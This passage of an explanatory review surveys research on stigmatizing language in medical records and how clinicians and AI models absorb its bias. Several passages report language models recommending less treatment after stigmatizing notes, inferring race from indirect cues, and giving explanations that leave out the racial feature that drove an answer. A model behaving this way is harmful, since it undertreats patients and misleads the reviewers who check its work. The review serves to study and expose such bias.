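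Students who read the stigmatizing account chose less effective treatment. The effect was small, with the wording explaining 1.3% of the variation in the students' scores. If the wording had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 37 such trials (p = 0.027). Addiction teaching explained more of the variation, at 3.3%. Students who had received more of it chose better treatment, but they did not have better attitudes toward such patients. Sheth and colleagues suggest that teaching could offset the effect of the language. Their data are consistent with that, but students were not randomly assigned to the teaching, and those with an interest in addiction may have sought it out.

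A smaller trial, *Transmission of Bias in the Medical Record*, randomized 75 residents in physical medicine and rehabilitation. Those who read the stigmatizing vignette scored 4.8 points lower on attitudes toward the patient, but the two groups' attitudes toward disability did not differ. The wording seems to have changed what the residents thought of this patient but not of disabled people in general, so a hospital that screened its staff with a general test of prejudice could miss this kind of effect.

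### Spoken handoffs and memory

Clinicians also describe patients aloud when one shift hands over to the next. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) took six real handoffs about Black patients, three adults and three children. Each contained one of three kinds of bias: stereotype, blame or doubt. The researchers wrote a neutral version of each handoff and recorded both versions, leaving out any mention of race. Then 142 residents and 27 senior medical students each listened to handoffs about three patients, with the biased or neutral version of each chosen at random. After each handoff, they answered a question about a clinical fact, wrote down their main takeaways and rated their attitudes toward the patient.

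| Kind of bias | Correct recall after biased version | Correct recall after neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 89% | 91% |
| Blame | 77% | 93% |
| Doubt | 98% | 93% |
| All handoffs | 88% | 92% |

Of the three kinds of bias tested, the difference in recall was statistically significant only for blame, and it remains significant after correcting for the three tests. The overall difference was not significant, and recall was, if anything, slightly better after handoffs that expressed doubt.

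The result for blame may be due to how the instruction was phrased rather than to the blame itself. The question about the adult patient, a woman with diabetes and ovarian cancer, was what to do if her glucose fell below 300, and the answer was to let her eat. The neutral speaker said, "You can remove her NPO status and order her a diet" (NPO means nothing by mouth). The biased speaker said, "You can let her eat if she's bugging you," which listeners may have forgotten because it did not sound like an instruction. Wesevich and colleagues note that the biased versions were more colloquial and 16 seconds longer on average.

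The effect on attitudes was more consistent. Empathy averaged 3.1 out of 5 after biased handoffs and 3.3 after neutral ones, and the other ratings were also lower after biased handoffs. The exception was a 14-year-old boy whose doctor doubted that he was having an allergic reaction because he was "a pretty darn anxious kid". Total scores for him were almost the same in both versions. Listeners with more empathy also remembered more, even after adjustment for which version they had heard, but this comparison was not randomized, and attentive listeners may score higher on both empathy and recall.

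Only 23% of the people invited took part, and those who volunteer for a survey about communication may not be typical. The results for attitudes probably apply to written notes better than the results for recall, because memory matters less when a clinician can reread the note.

### Errors and outcomes in real patients

None of these experiments involved a patient who could be harmed. To study harm to patients, researchers have to go back to hospital records, where it is hard to determine what caused the harm.

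*Stigmatizing Language, Patient Demographics, and Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (Brooks, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,347 admissions to 29 hospitals in 2019. All the patients had died or moved to intensive care within 48 hours of admission. Clinicians who had already agreed to review these records for diagnostic errors (missed chances to make a correct or timely diagnosis) also noted any stigmatizing language. They found errors in 23.2% of admissions and stigmatizing language in 5.1%.

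Dr. Wilson, a Yale physician, reports in a commentary in The Hospitalist that stigmatizing language appeared in the records of 8.2% of patients with a diagnostic error and 4.1% of those without. These percentages imply that about 38% of patients with such language in their records had an error, compared with 22% of the others. More than nine in ten patients with an error had no such language in their records, so it could account for only a small part of diagnostic errors.

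After adjustment, Brooks and colleagues linked the language to two kinds of failure in particular: delays in care when the patient first arrived (odds ratio 1.9, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.9) and problems in communicating with patients and caregivers (odds ratio 3.8, 1.2 to 12.0). The second interval is so wide that the true association could be slight or very large. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction.

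These associations could arise in at least three ways even if no treating clinician was swayed by a note. A patient who is confused, intoxicated or in great distress is harder to diagnose and also more likely to exasperate the staff. A conversation that goes badly can lead to both a communication failure and an irritated note, so the wording may result from the failure. A reviewer who has just read a contemptuous remark may also be more inclined to conclude that its author made a mistake.

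One case shows how hard the separation is. Brooks described to the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck a young man who came in with numb, weak limbs. The notes recorded his yelling, his aggression and his requests for narcotics, and a clinician wrote that his condition "is most likely due to malingering". He had Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes a spreading paralysis, and he died when his breathing muscles failed. "Malingering" was both stigmatizing language and the wrong diagnosis. The clinician who wrote it already thought it likely, so reading the note was not what misled them. The record doesn't show who opened it next or what they would have done otherwise, so it is unclear whether the word misled anyone else. Brooks told Relias Media that the exact mechanism is unknown.

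Neutral wording would help directly if notes mislead their readers, but if notes mostly reveal what the writer already believes, the patient would get the same poor care even though the record was more polite. Wilson makes this point and adds that a disparaging remark also "sets a tone" for the rest of the team. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* likewise treats the language as both a marker of bias and one possible route to harm.

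### A cohort with no clear difference in outcomes

*Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* (Bradford, Bratches and colleagues, 2024) examined 221 hospital stays at the University of California Davis Medical Center in 2020, 64 of which had stigmatizing language in the admission note or discharge summary. The researchers expected such language to be associated with less addiction treatment, more patients leaving against medical advice and more readmissions.

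| Outcome | With stigmatizing language | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started addiction medication | 17.2% | 5.7% | 0.99 (0.33 to 2.98) |
| Left against medical advice | 17.2% | 8.3% | 1.09 (0.34 to 3.48) |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 10.9% | 25.5% | 0.77 (0.23 to 2.35) |
| Average billed cost | $100,982 | $143,515 | 1.00 |

None of the differences was significant after adjustment. Before adjustment, two were: patients with stigmatizing language in their notes were more likely to start treatment and less likely to return to hospital, both contrary to what the researchers expected. This is probably because the groups contained different kinds of patients. Among those with stigmatizing language in their notes, 77% used several drugs and 17% had chronic pain, compared with 27% and 64% of the other patients. A patient whose opioid problem began with prescriptions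 for back pain may have little need for addiction medication and many reasons to return to hospital.

Bradford and colleagues conclude that the language "did not have a measurable effect on these major outcomes", but only 20 patients started medication and 24 left against medical advice. The intervals range from about a third of the odds to about three times the odds, so the study cannot rule out effects much larger than those in the experiments. The statistical model also used the outcomes to predict the language and adjusted each outcome for the others, which is an awkward way to estimate the language's effect.

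The stigmatizing language was also mild. Of the 66 stigmatizing terms the researchers recorded, 63 were "abuse" where guidance prefers "use". The official diagnosis codes still include "opioid abuse", so a physician may write it with no ill feeling. Finding no harm from that word would be little evidence that "drug-seeking" or "insists" is harmless.

Another study, which Bradford and colleagues cite, did find that patients in hospital with infections related to opioid use were more likely to have a documented plan for continuing treatment if their notes followed recommended wording. But the wording may not have led to the plans, since a conscientious physician might well both choose words carefully and arrange follow-up.

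The vignette trials therefore provide the best evidence, across several illnesses, that wording changes how clinicians judge a patient. No one has measured how much it changes real care. To do so, a hospital could hardly add contemptuous language to patients' notes on purpose, but it could remove such language from a random half of the records and compare the care that followed.

### A reviewer who reads the same note

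A clinician who checks a model's output against the patient's record reads the same wording the model was given, and bias in that wording can be hard to notice. In the sickle cell experiment, the researchers also asked how much the admitting physician seemed to like, respect and empathize with Mr. R. Among readers of the stigmatizing note, 45% thought the physician's attitude was neutral or positive. Many of the others could name the stigmatizing phrases when asked, most often "narcotic dependent" and "in our ED frequently", but the residents among them had already chosen his treatment by then.

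Health care professionals often find some of this language acceptable. In the randomized trial *Effect of Exposure to Visual Campaigns and Narrative Vignettes on Addiction Stigma*, 81% of professionals in the control group considered "substance abuse" appropriate for clinical use, and 46% said the same of "addict". A poster campaign combined with a patient's story lowered approval of "substance abuse" by about 23 percentage points, which would still leave more than half approving of it.

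Suppose a model drafts a pain plan from the stigmatizing note about Mr. R, and the wording makes its dose too low. A resident who reads the note to check the draft is likely to have a lower dose in mind too, so the draft looks reasonable. If the wording didn't affect the model and the dose is right, the resident may still reduce it. If the developer then trains the model on clinicians' edits, it learns the lower dose from the person who was supposed to correct it. Both cases are inferences from how clinicians read notes, since none of these experiments asked anyone to check a model's work. Researchers have since run the same kind of experiment on language models.

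The treating clinician can examine the patient as well as read the note, but a clinician hired by a developer to rate answers about old records has only the note.

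## How a model trained on clinicians' notes and decisions learns their bias

A patient's record can pass bias to a model through the target or through the input. The target is whatever developers train the model to predict, such as the dose of morphine that a clinician ordered. If clinicians gave some patients too little, the low dose counts as the correct answer in training. The input is the text the model uses to make its prediction, and it can be biased even when the target is sound. For example, the target may be whether the patient survived, while the input is a note in which a clinician called the patient "combative".

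Biased targets are a more serious problem than biased notes. A model that fits unbiased targets well is right on average, even if the notes are unkind, but fitting biased targets more closely makes its errors more like the clinicians'.

### How a model learns a penalty from recorded treatment

Suppose that clinicians undertreat one group of patients, group A, by the same amount each time. For any patient, let y be the right amount of treatment and z the amount in the record. A is 1 for a patient in group A and 0 for anyone else, and b is the size of the penalty:

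z = y − b·A

A developer trains a model to predict z from the patient's note, x, which does not name the group. If the developer measures error by the squared difference, as is usual for amounts, the best possible prediction for patients with a given note is the average of their recorded treatments. Call that prediction f(x), and write E[z | x] for the average of z among patients whose note is x. Since A averages to the share of those patients who belong to group A, P(A=1 | x),

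f(x) = E[z | x] = E[y | x] − b·P(A=1 | x)

The model subtracts the whole penalty when the note shows for certain that the patient is in group A, and half of it when the chances are even. It does not need to work out the patient's group as a separate step, because the subtraction follows from fitting the record. No two real notes are identical, so in practice the model averages over notes that are alike in ways it can detect. The result also holds for a yes-or-no treatment if y and z are probabilities of treatment, and for any other supervision signal with the same penalty, such as a rating.

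For example, suppose the right treatment rate is 80% for everyone and b is 0.30, so clinicians treat only 50% of group A. The groups are equal in size. The notes partly reveal each patient's group, so the inferred probability of being in group A averages 0.65 for patients in that group and 0.35 for the others.

- For group A, the model's average penalty is 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195, and it recommends treatment at a rate of 60.5%.
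- For the other patients, the average penalty is 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105, and the rate is 69.5%.
- The gap between the groups is 0.09.

Total undertreatment is unchanged, even though the gap is 0.09 rather than 0.30. The penalty averages 0.15 across all patients for both the clinicians and the model. The model applies part of that penalty to people outside group A whose notes resemble those of group A, and an audit that only compared the two groups would miss that part.

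More data of the same kind would not remove the penalty, because clinicians share the bias and it stays in f(x) however many records the model averages. Longer notes or a more capable model could widen the gap, because better evidence of group membership pushes the two averages further apart. If the notes identified the group perfectly, the averages would be 1 and 0 and the gap would be the full 0.30. If the notes revealed nothing about group membership, the gap would disappear, but every patient would still lose 0.15.

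Real penalties vary from patient to patient. If clinicians undertreat mainly patients whose notes contain the words "narcotic dependent", a model can learn to subtract the penalty when those words appear, whether or not they reveal the patient's race.

### How much a note reveals about race

The size of the gap depends on how well a model can infer the group from the text. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured how well models can infer race from nurses' notes. The notes covered 28,032 patients from the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-III and 29,807 from Columbia University Medical Center in New York, all of whom had described themselves as either Black or White.

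The researchers first removed explicit mentions of race, which they found by training a simple model to predict race and reading through the words it relied on most. They deleted terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". At Columbia, they also deleted the neighborhoods, area codes and hospitals that acted as proxies for race. They then trained four models on the remaining text. The best one combined two methods that count words and ignore their order.

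The model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Here, the AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.83 means that the model ranked 83% of such pairs correctly, which is different from classifying 83% of patients correctly.

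Many of the words that pointed to a patient's race had nothing to do with attitudes. "Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) pointed to Black patients, and "kosher" and "husband" to White patients. In the Boston notes, nurses mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women.

Words about skin were among the strongest cues to a patient's race. "Reddened", "pale" and "ecchymotic" (bruised) suggested that a patient was White, though nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suspect that staff may be missing them on darker skin. If so, Black patients' notes are biased by omission, and searching for stigmatizing words would not reveal the problem.

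The use of judgmental words also differed by race, but less clearly. "Difficult" appeared in the Boston notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients. Some of that difference came from "difficult stick", which describes a patient whose veins are hard to find. At Columbia, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients.

To test how much the result depended on a few words, the researchers removed the 25 words most predictive of each race from the Boston notes. The AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.73, still well above guessing. Deleting stigmatizing language from notes would therefore leave most of the racial signal, which a model could still use to reproduce a racial penalty in the recorded treatment.

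### A simulated treatment gap

Adam and colleagues tested this with real notes and an invented treatment. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from the Boston data and randomly assigned half of them an imaginary condition that called for treatment. They then assigned the treatment less often to Black patients with the condition than to White patients with it. With a bias of 10 percentage points, for instance, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received the treatment.

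A simple model then learned to predict treatment from the redacted notes and from whether the patient had the condition. The researchers had assigned the condition at random, so Black and White patients needed the treatment equally often. Any consistent racial gap in the model's recommendations therefore had to come from racial cues in the text. Over 100 simulations, a treatment gap of 10 points in the training data produced an average gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a gap of 30 points produced one of nearly 10.

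Both results are close to what the formula predicts. The model's gap was about a third of the clinicians' gap at each level, as expected if the model's gap grows in proportion to b. If a model's scores for two equal groups follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.83 implies average inferred probabilities of about 0.66 and 0.34. A penalty of 0.30 then gives a gap of about 0.10, which also fits the size of the model's gap.

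The match is this close partly by luck. The treatment model learned from only about 3,200 patients, far fewer than the models that predicted race, so it probably picked up the racial cues less well. The paper also reports recommendations, whereas the formula gives probabilities, and a cutoff between "treat" and "don't treat" can hide or exaggerate a gap. Predictions of 60% and 70% lead to the same recommendation if the cutoff is 50%, but to opposite ones if it is 65%.

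The simulation shows that ordinary notes contain enough information for a model to pass on a racial gap even when it isn't given anyone's race. It does not show how large the gap would be in a working hospital, where clinicians' bias is less uniform and more closely tied to the patient's illness than in the simulation.

### Whether physicians could see the same cues

The researchers also asked 42 physicians to read ten of the redacted Boston notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients, and to identify each patient's race. The physicians were right 54% of the time. They did better on the notes of White patients (70%) than on those of Black patients (37%), probably because they tended to answer "White" when unsure. They said they were guessing completely on about three quarters of their answers. Of the 43 answers they gave with "some idea" of the patient's race, 40% were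 right, a lower share than among the rest.

The survey does not fairly compare physicians with the model. The researchers chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was undecided, so it would also have scored about half on these ten. Their best models could normally use all of a patient's notes, about 24 on average in Boston.

This is still a problem for oversight. If a model recommends slightly less treatment for patients whose notes mention asthma but no husband, a physician who reviews one recommendation at a time cannot tell that the model has in effect inferred the patient's race, and each recommendation may look reasonable. Adam and colleagues point out that even a tool that highlighted the words behind each prediction would not help much, because the physician would not recognize them as racial cues. The racial gap in recommended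 treatment appears only when someone compares recommendations across many patients whose race is on record.

### Race in newer language models

The models in *Write It Like You See It* are simple by current standards, but the larger models studied since also carry racial information. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model released in 2024, to summarize hospital stays from a successor to MIMIC-III. They left the recorded race out of the prompt, then trained small classifiers to recover it from the model's internal representation of the prompt, a list of numbers computed from the text.

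With five equal racial groups, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifiers were right about 32% of the time when they used an average over the whole prompt, and an instruction to be neutral about demographics did not lower this figure. Fine-tuning designed to hide race reduced accuracy to almost 20% when the classifiers used one internal representation, but accuracy stayed near 32% when they used the average over the prompt.

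The summaries also retained some information about race. A classifier given only the model's summaries identified the recorded race about 31% of the time, and one given clinicians' summaries did so about 30% of the time. A model later trained on either kind of summary would therefore still receive some of that information.

This information is hard to remove because it has no single location in the model. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that in the model OLMo-7B, information about gender was concentrated in a small part of the model, while information about race was more spread out.

 

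In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), researchers found the neurons most active in response to racial and ethnic cues and reversed the sign of their output, but the biased behavior continued.

### When the target is an outcome

A developer can try to avoid copying clinicians' decisions by training the model to predict what happened to patients instead, but this does not always work. The outcome may be a poor measure of what matters, as healthcare cost is of medical need, or it may be recorded only for patients whom a clinician chose to test.

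Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, analyzed this selection mathematically. Their main example is a police force that searches pedestrians for contraband, but the reasoning carries over to medical tests. Suppose patients in two groups have identical records and 25% of each group have a disease. Half the patients show a sign that clinicians notice but do not write down. Of those with the sign, 40% have the disease, compared with 10% of those without it. Clinicians scan everyone in group B, but in group A they scan only patients with the sign.

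| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a clinician ordered a scan | 50% | 100% |
| Disease, using scanned patients only | 40% | 25% |
| Disease, counting unscanned patients as healthy | 20% | 25% |

A model that predicts the clinician's decision inherits the bias against group A. A model that learns only from scan results overestimates group A's risk, because the group A patients who got a scan were sicker than their records suggest. It would therefore send more of the group's members for scans. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that it grows as the clinician becomes more biased. The reversal occurs only if the clinician acts on something missing from the record and the scan is accurate.

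The last row is probably the most relevant to hospital records, where a patient who was never tested usually has no diagnosis. If a developer treats the missing diagnosis as a sign of health, the model learns that the undertested group has less disease. Rambachan and Roth note that this practice is common in certain medical applications.

### Stigmatizing words as input to a mortality model

Death in hospital is a better target because hospitals record it for every patient and it does not depend on a clinician's opinion. Poor care can cause a death, but the record of the death is still correct. Researchers can therefore use it to test the effect of biased input separately from bias in the target. In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict deaths from the intensive care notes in MIMIC-III. They built it from scratch so that it would not carry over associations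 from earlier training.

To identify stigmatizing language, the researchers searched the notes for 33 terms based on the work of Himmelstein and colleagues. They did not check the context, and the terms include "user", "habit" and "compliance", which in intensive care can also mean how easily the lungs stretch. The search flagged 21.5% of notes, compared with 2.5% in Himmelstein and colleagues' study, so many matches were probably harmless. At least one term appeared in 24.2% of notes about Black patients and 22.4% of notes about White patients.

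One note described a man who had fallen down some steps and was "very combative" when he regained consciousness. He later died. The model put his risk of death at 48%, just below the 50% cutoff for predicting death. Without the word "combative", its estimate rose to 60%. When the researchers kept the word and added "Pt is an African American", the estimate fell from 48% to 32%. Adding "Pt is a Caucasian" instead made almost no difference.

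The average effect across the test notes was much smaller. Among notes that contained a listed term, removing the terms raised the share of deaths the model predicted from 57.3% to 58.3%. Removing the same number of words at random had almost no effect.

The researchers then removed the terms from the notes before training. They compared models by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted deaths that were real) with recall (the share of real deaths that the model predicted). If precision is P and recall is R, F1 is 2PR / (P + R). The published scores appear to average the F1 for deaths with the F1 for survivals. These are the results in the paper's latest version, from June 2023:

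| Notes and terms removed before training | F1, White patients | F1, Black patients | White lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours, none | 64.11% | 61.14% | 2.97 |
| First 24 hours, all listed terms | 63.78% | 63.73% | 0.05 |
| First 24 hours, central clinicians' terms only | 64.04% | 68.71% | −4.67 |
| Whole stay, none | 64.08% | 63.39% | 0.69 |
| Whole stay, all listed terms | 65.91% | 66.15% | −0.24 |
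| Whole stay, central clinicians' terms only | 66.35% | 68.27% | −1.92 |

The paper's most striking result, the fall from 2.97 points to 0.05, applies only to notes from the first 24 hours. With notes from the whole stay, the gap started at 0.69 points. The scores come without margins of error, and only about 7% of the notes concerned Black patients, so a few more or fewer deaths could have changed the figures noticeably.

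Liu and colleagues counted the patients each clinician shared with other clinicians. The "central" clinicians in the table are those whose total was above average. Nearly all of them (98.6%) had used a listed term at least once, compared with 89.4% of the others. The researchers suggest that people who know their colleagues well feel freer to write harshly. A simpler explanation is that central clinicians had more chances to use a term because they wrote more notes, about 340 each compared with 240 for the others.

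Liu and colleagues conclude that removing only the central clinicians' terms is the better way to make the model fair. Their figures do not support this if fairness means equal performance. In the first 24 hours, the model performed 2.97 points better for White patients before the change and 4.67 points better for Black patients after it. Overall accuracy did not fall much, and performance for Black patients improved, but such a large swing from deleting some of the same words suggests that the results are unstable. The abstract of a conference version, *The Impact of Stigmatizing Language in EHR Notes on AI Performance* (2023), recommends removing stigmatizing language and does not mention central clinicians.

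The study is therefore weak evidence that stigmatizing words make predictions less accurate for Black patients. It also doesn't address biased targets, where the decision a model learns to predict is itself biased. If the model had been trained to predict morphine doses, removing the words from its input would not have changed the low doses in the training data.

### Word associations from pretraining

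In pretraining, the notes are both input and target, so a model can learn to associate a group with a word even if no treatment decision is involved. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) looked for such associations in an early language model. They took SciBERT, a model trained on scientific text, and trained it further on the notes in MIMIC-III.

They tested the model by having it fill in blanks in sentences modeled on real notes, such as "this is a 50 yo [blank] with a hx of heroin addiction" ("hx" means history). For each sentence, they divided the probability of a male or female word by its probability when the sentence did not name the condition. They used the logarithm of this ratio as a score, which is positive if naming the condition makes the word more likely. The scores for male and female words differed significantly in two of eight topics before the model was trained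 on notes, and in seven afterwards.

Most of the shifts were toward men, who were the majority of patients with most of the conditions in the notes. Hypertension is about equally common in men and women, but 56% of the patients whose notes mentioned it were men, and the model came to favor male words. The model also favored men for mental illness, even though women were a slight majority of the patients whose notes mentioned it.

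In the paper's opening example, a model was given a sentence about a patient who became "belligerent and violent" and completed it with White patients going to a hospital and Black patients going to prison. The model was SciBERT before it had trained on any clinical notes, so the association came from scientific text or from the way the sentence was built.

Zhang and colleagues also used their clinical model for 57 prediction tasks, such as identifying heart failure, and compared its recall between groups. Recall differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks, and was higher for men in eight of them. It differed significantly for Black patients in five tasks, and was higher for them in only one. It differed significantly for Hispanic patients in seven tasks, and was lower for them in all seven. The researchers did not try to separate the possible causes, which include bias, smaller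 samples and harder cases. The diagnoses came from billing codes, so the targets may have been biased too.

The researchers then tried to remove gender from the model by penalizing it during training whenever a second model could detect the patient's gender. The number of tasks with a significant difference in recall fell from 13 to nine, but a new classifier could still extract information about gender.

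A more recent test suggests that a model does not simply copy the associations in its training notes. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested ClinicalBERT, an older model trained on the MIMIC-III database. The study inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from the same database and measured how they changed the probability of particular words. Of 32 significant changes, 21 went in the opposite direction from the word's actual frequency in patients' notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man.

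Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises within the model and is not inherited from the notes, but the evidence for this is limited. If the model's changes were unrelated to the notes, about 16 of the 32 would go the wrong way by chance. The observed 21 is not clearly more than that, although 12 of 15 for Black patients is harder to attribute to chance.

The test may also have missed associations that the model learned. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a mention of race in only 4.3% of the MIMIC-III discharge summaries they studied. ClinicalBERT therefore had few chances to learn which words follow "Black". It may still have learned that "refused" tends to appear with other features of Black patients' notes, but a test that inserts the name of a race cannot detect an association that depends on such proxies.

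Ahsan and Wallace looked for proxies inside two versions of Gemma 2, a general language model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

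The researchers then strengthened this feature while the model read summaries of hospital stays, and asked it whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version of the model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. These figures overstate what would happen in normal use because the researchers strengthened the feature so much. Part of the increase may have come from the feature's link to violence and prison rather than to race.

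The models had to state the patient's race and then explain their answer, but none of the explanations gave race as a reason. In one example, strengthening the feature changed the answer from "no" to "yes", and the model attributed the risk to the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

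## How current language models respond to stigmatizing notes and write their own

Ahsan and Wallace exposed a bias in Gemma 2 by changing the model's internal activity. A clinician who uses a chatbot can change only the text it receives, and most recent studies work the same way. Researchers alter a note or a question and compare the answers. Depending on what they alter, they measure one of three things:

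- *Learned bias* is a tendency that training has left in the model. It affects the answers even when nothing in the prompt is stigmatizing.
- *Sensitivity to wording* is a change in the answer when the facts about a patient stay the same and only the description changes.
- *Stigmatizing output* is stigmatizing language in the text that the model writes.

Let s(x, w) be the amount of treatment a model recommends for a patient with facts x, described in wording w, and let y be the right amount. Then

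sensitivity = s(x, neutral) − s(x, stigmatizing)

learned undertreatment = y − s(x, neutral)

Suppose the right amount, y, is 8. One model recommends 5 after either note, so its sensitivity is 0 and its learned undertreatment is 3. Another recommends 8 after the neutral note and 5 after the stigmatizing one, so its sensitivity is 3 and its learned undertreatment is 0. Both models recommend 5 for a patient with the stigmatizing note, but removing the stigmatizing language would help only with the second. Two versions of a note are enough to measure sensitivity, but measuring learned undertreatment requires an independent reference for y.

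### Bias without a stigmatizing note

Some studies test for learned bias by naming a condition in neutral terms. In one described by Stanford University (2025), chatbots read short descriptions of people and answered standard questions about stigma, such as how willing they would be to work closely with the person. The answers showed more stigma toward alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than toward depression.

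A developer can train a model to answer such questions politely, so other researchers use less direct tests. For example, a study in Nature Health used 51 short stories in English and Chinese. In one, retold in Safety News' *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care*, a man named Nick hopes to share an apartment, and the model completes a sentence about what the current roommates decided. The models were 13 to 17 times more likely to write a negative story about a character with a health condition than about a healthy one. Among the 399 people given the same stories, the figure was up to 23 times.

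These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A rejection rate 13 times as high is 13% if the model rejects 1% of healthy characters, but 65% if it rejects 5%. A model that predicts rejection may also be describing how people treat someone with HIV rather than recommending it.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten models associated social groups with particular attributes, on a scale where zero means no bias. All ten scored above zero in every category, with the highest averages for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

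Models also apply stereotypes when they write about fictional patients. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, by Docking, Li and colleagues, examined 36,000 vignettes from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models tended to give a disease to patients of the race or gender they associated with it. DeepSeek-R1 justified its choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in" but cited no figures.

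All of these biases could arise without training on hospital notes. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 several established questionnaires about mental illness in both English and Chinese. Both models gave more stigmatizing answers in Chinese on every questionnaire. The most likely reason is that public writing about mental illness differs between the two languages.

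### Four patients, each in 15 versions

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang and colleagues, May 2026) directly tests language models' sensitivity to wording. The researchers wrote a neutral note about each of four invented patients, then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with stigmatizing ones. Seven of the replacements express doubt, seven express blame and seven malign the patient's character. The sickle cell note closely follows the one about Mr. R from the 2018 experiment.

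Each note had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine contained one, four or seven replacements of a single kind, and five contained a random mix of one, four, seven, 14 or all 21. The researchers made 128 variants of every version by changing the patient's name, age, gender and race. The sickle cell patient was always Black, so for that note they varied sexual orientation instead of race, by changing the patient's partner. This produced 1,920 prompts per condition for each model, or 69,120 in total.

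The nine models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5. For the main test, the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or, where they could not, set it to the minimum. Each model had to choose one of four treatments, listed in shuffled order.

| Patient | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
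| Sickle cell disease, severe pain | Ketorolac (not an opioid) | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity, knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis, swollen legs | Stress adherence to treatment | Also admit to remove fluid, or also refer for transplant evaluation | Both |
| Possible fibromyalgia | Stress adherence to treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or also complete forms for workplace accommodations | Both |

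The treatment score is the average number of points. If one answer in five moved from a middle option to the lowest, the score would fall by 10 points.

The models also completed a ten-question attitude scale similar to the one in the 2018 experiment. Higher scores again mean more positive attitudes. The questions cover how much the clinician likes and respects the patient, and how likely the patient is to ignore advice, abuse drugs or manipulate staff.

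### Effects on treatment and attitudes

All nine models tended to recommend less treatment after reading stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a significant change, and scores fell further as the researchers added more. Some models' treatment choices stayed fairly stable for some conditions, but attitude scores fell for every model and every condition. The paper's charts show the sizes of these drops, and its text ranks them.

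| | Treatment score | Attitude score |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmful kind of language | Doubt | Blame |
| Condition with the largest drop | Fibromyalgia | Sickle cell disease |
| Models with the largest drop | Qwen and DeepSeek | Gemini |
| Model with the smallest drop | GLM | Claude |

Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia was most affected because no laboratory test confirms it, so a model has little information except the patient's account. Treatment scores fell least for sickle cell disease, perhaps because standard protocols for treating pain crises limit the effect of the wording. Another possible reason is that the models' training data already included the 2018 notes and articles explaining what was wrong with them.

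The ranking of models is less informative than it looks because each drop is measured from that model's own score on the neutral note. If a model gives a patient little treatment after the neutral note, its score can't fall much. GLM's small drop therefore shows that its choices were stable, but doesn't show whether they were good.

Statistical significance also means less here than in a trial with human readers. The 128 variants of a version are near-copies of one note, so a significant result shows that a model reacts consistently to those phrases in that note. Whether it would react the same way to other patients' notes depends on how typical these four notes are, which testing more variants of them would not show.

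Huang and colleagues interpret the lower attitude scores as damage to the model's "underlying computational representation of the patient". But they measured only the models' answers, and several of the questions ask for predictions that the note could reasonably affect. If a note reports that a patient "refused" three treatments, a model may rate him as more likely to ignore advice simply because of that history. This explanation applies less well to the questions about liking and respect. However, the prompt begins "You are a clinician", so a model may be predicting how the clinician who wrote such a note would answer.

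The paper also describes the models as making human biases worse. No clinicians took the same test, so the study cannot show whether the models are more sensitive to wording than people are.

### Wording compared with race and gender

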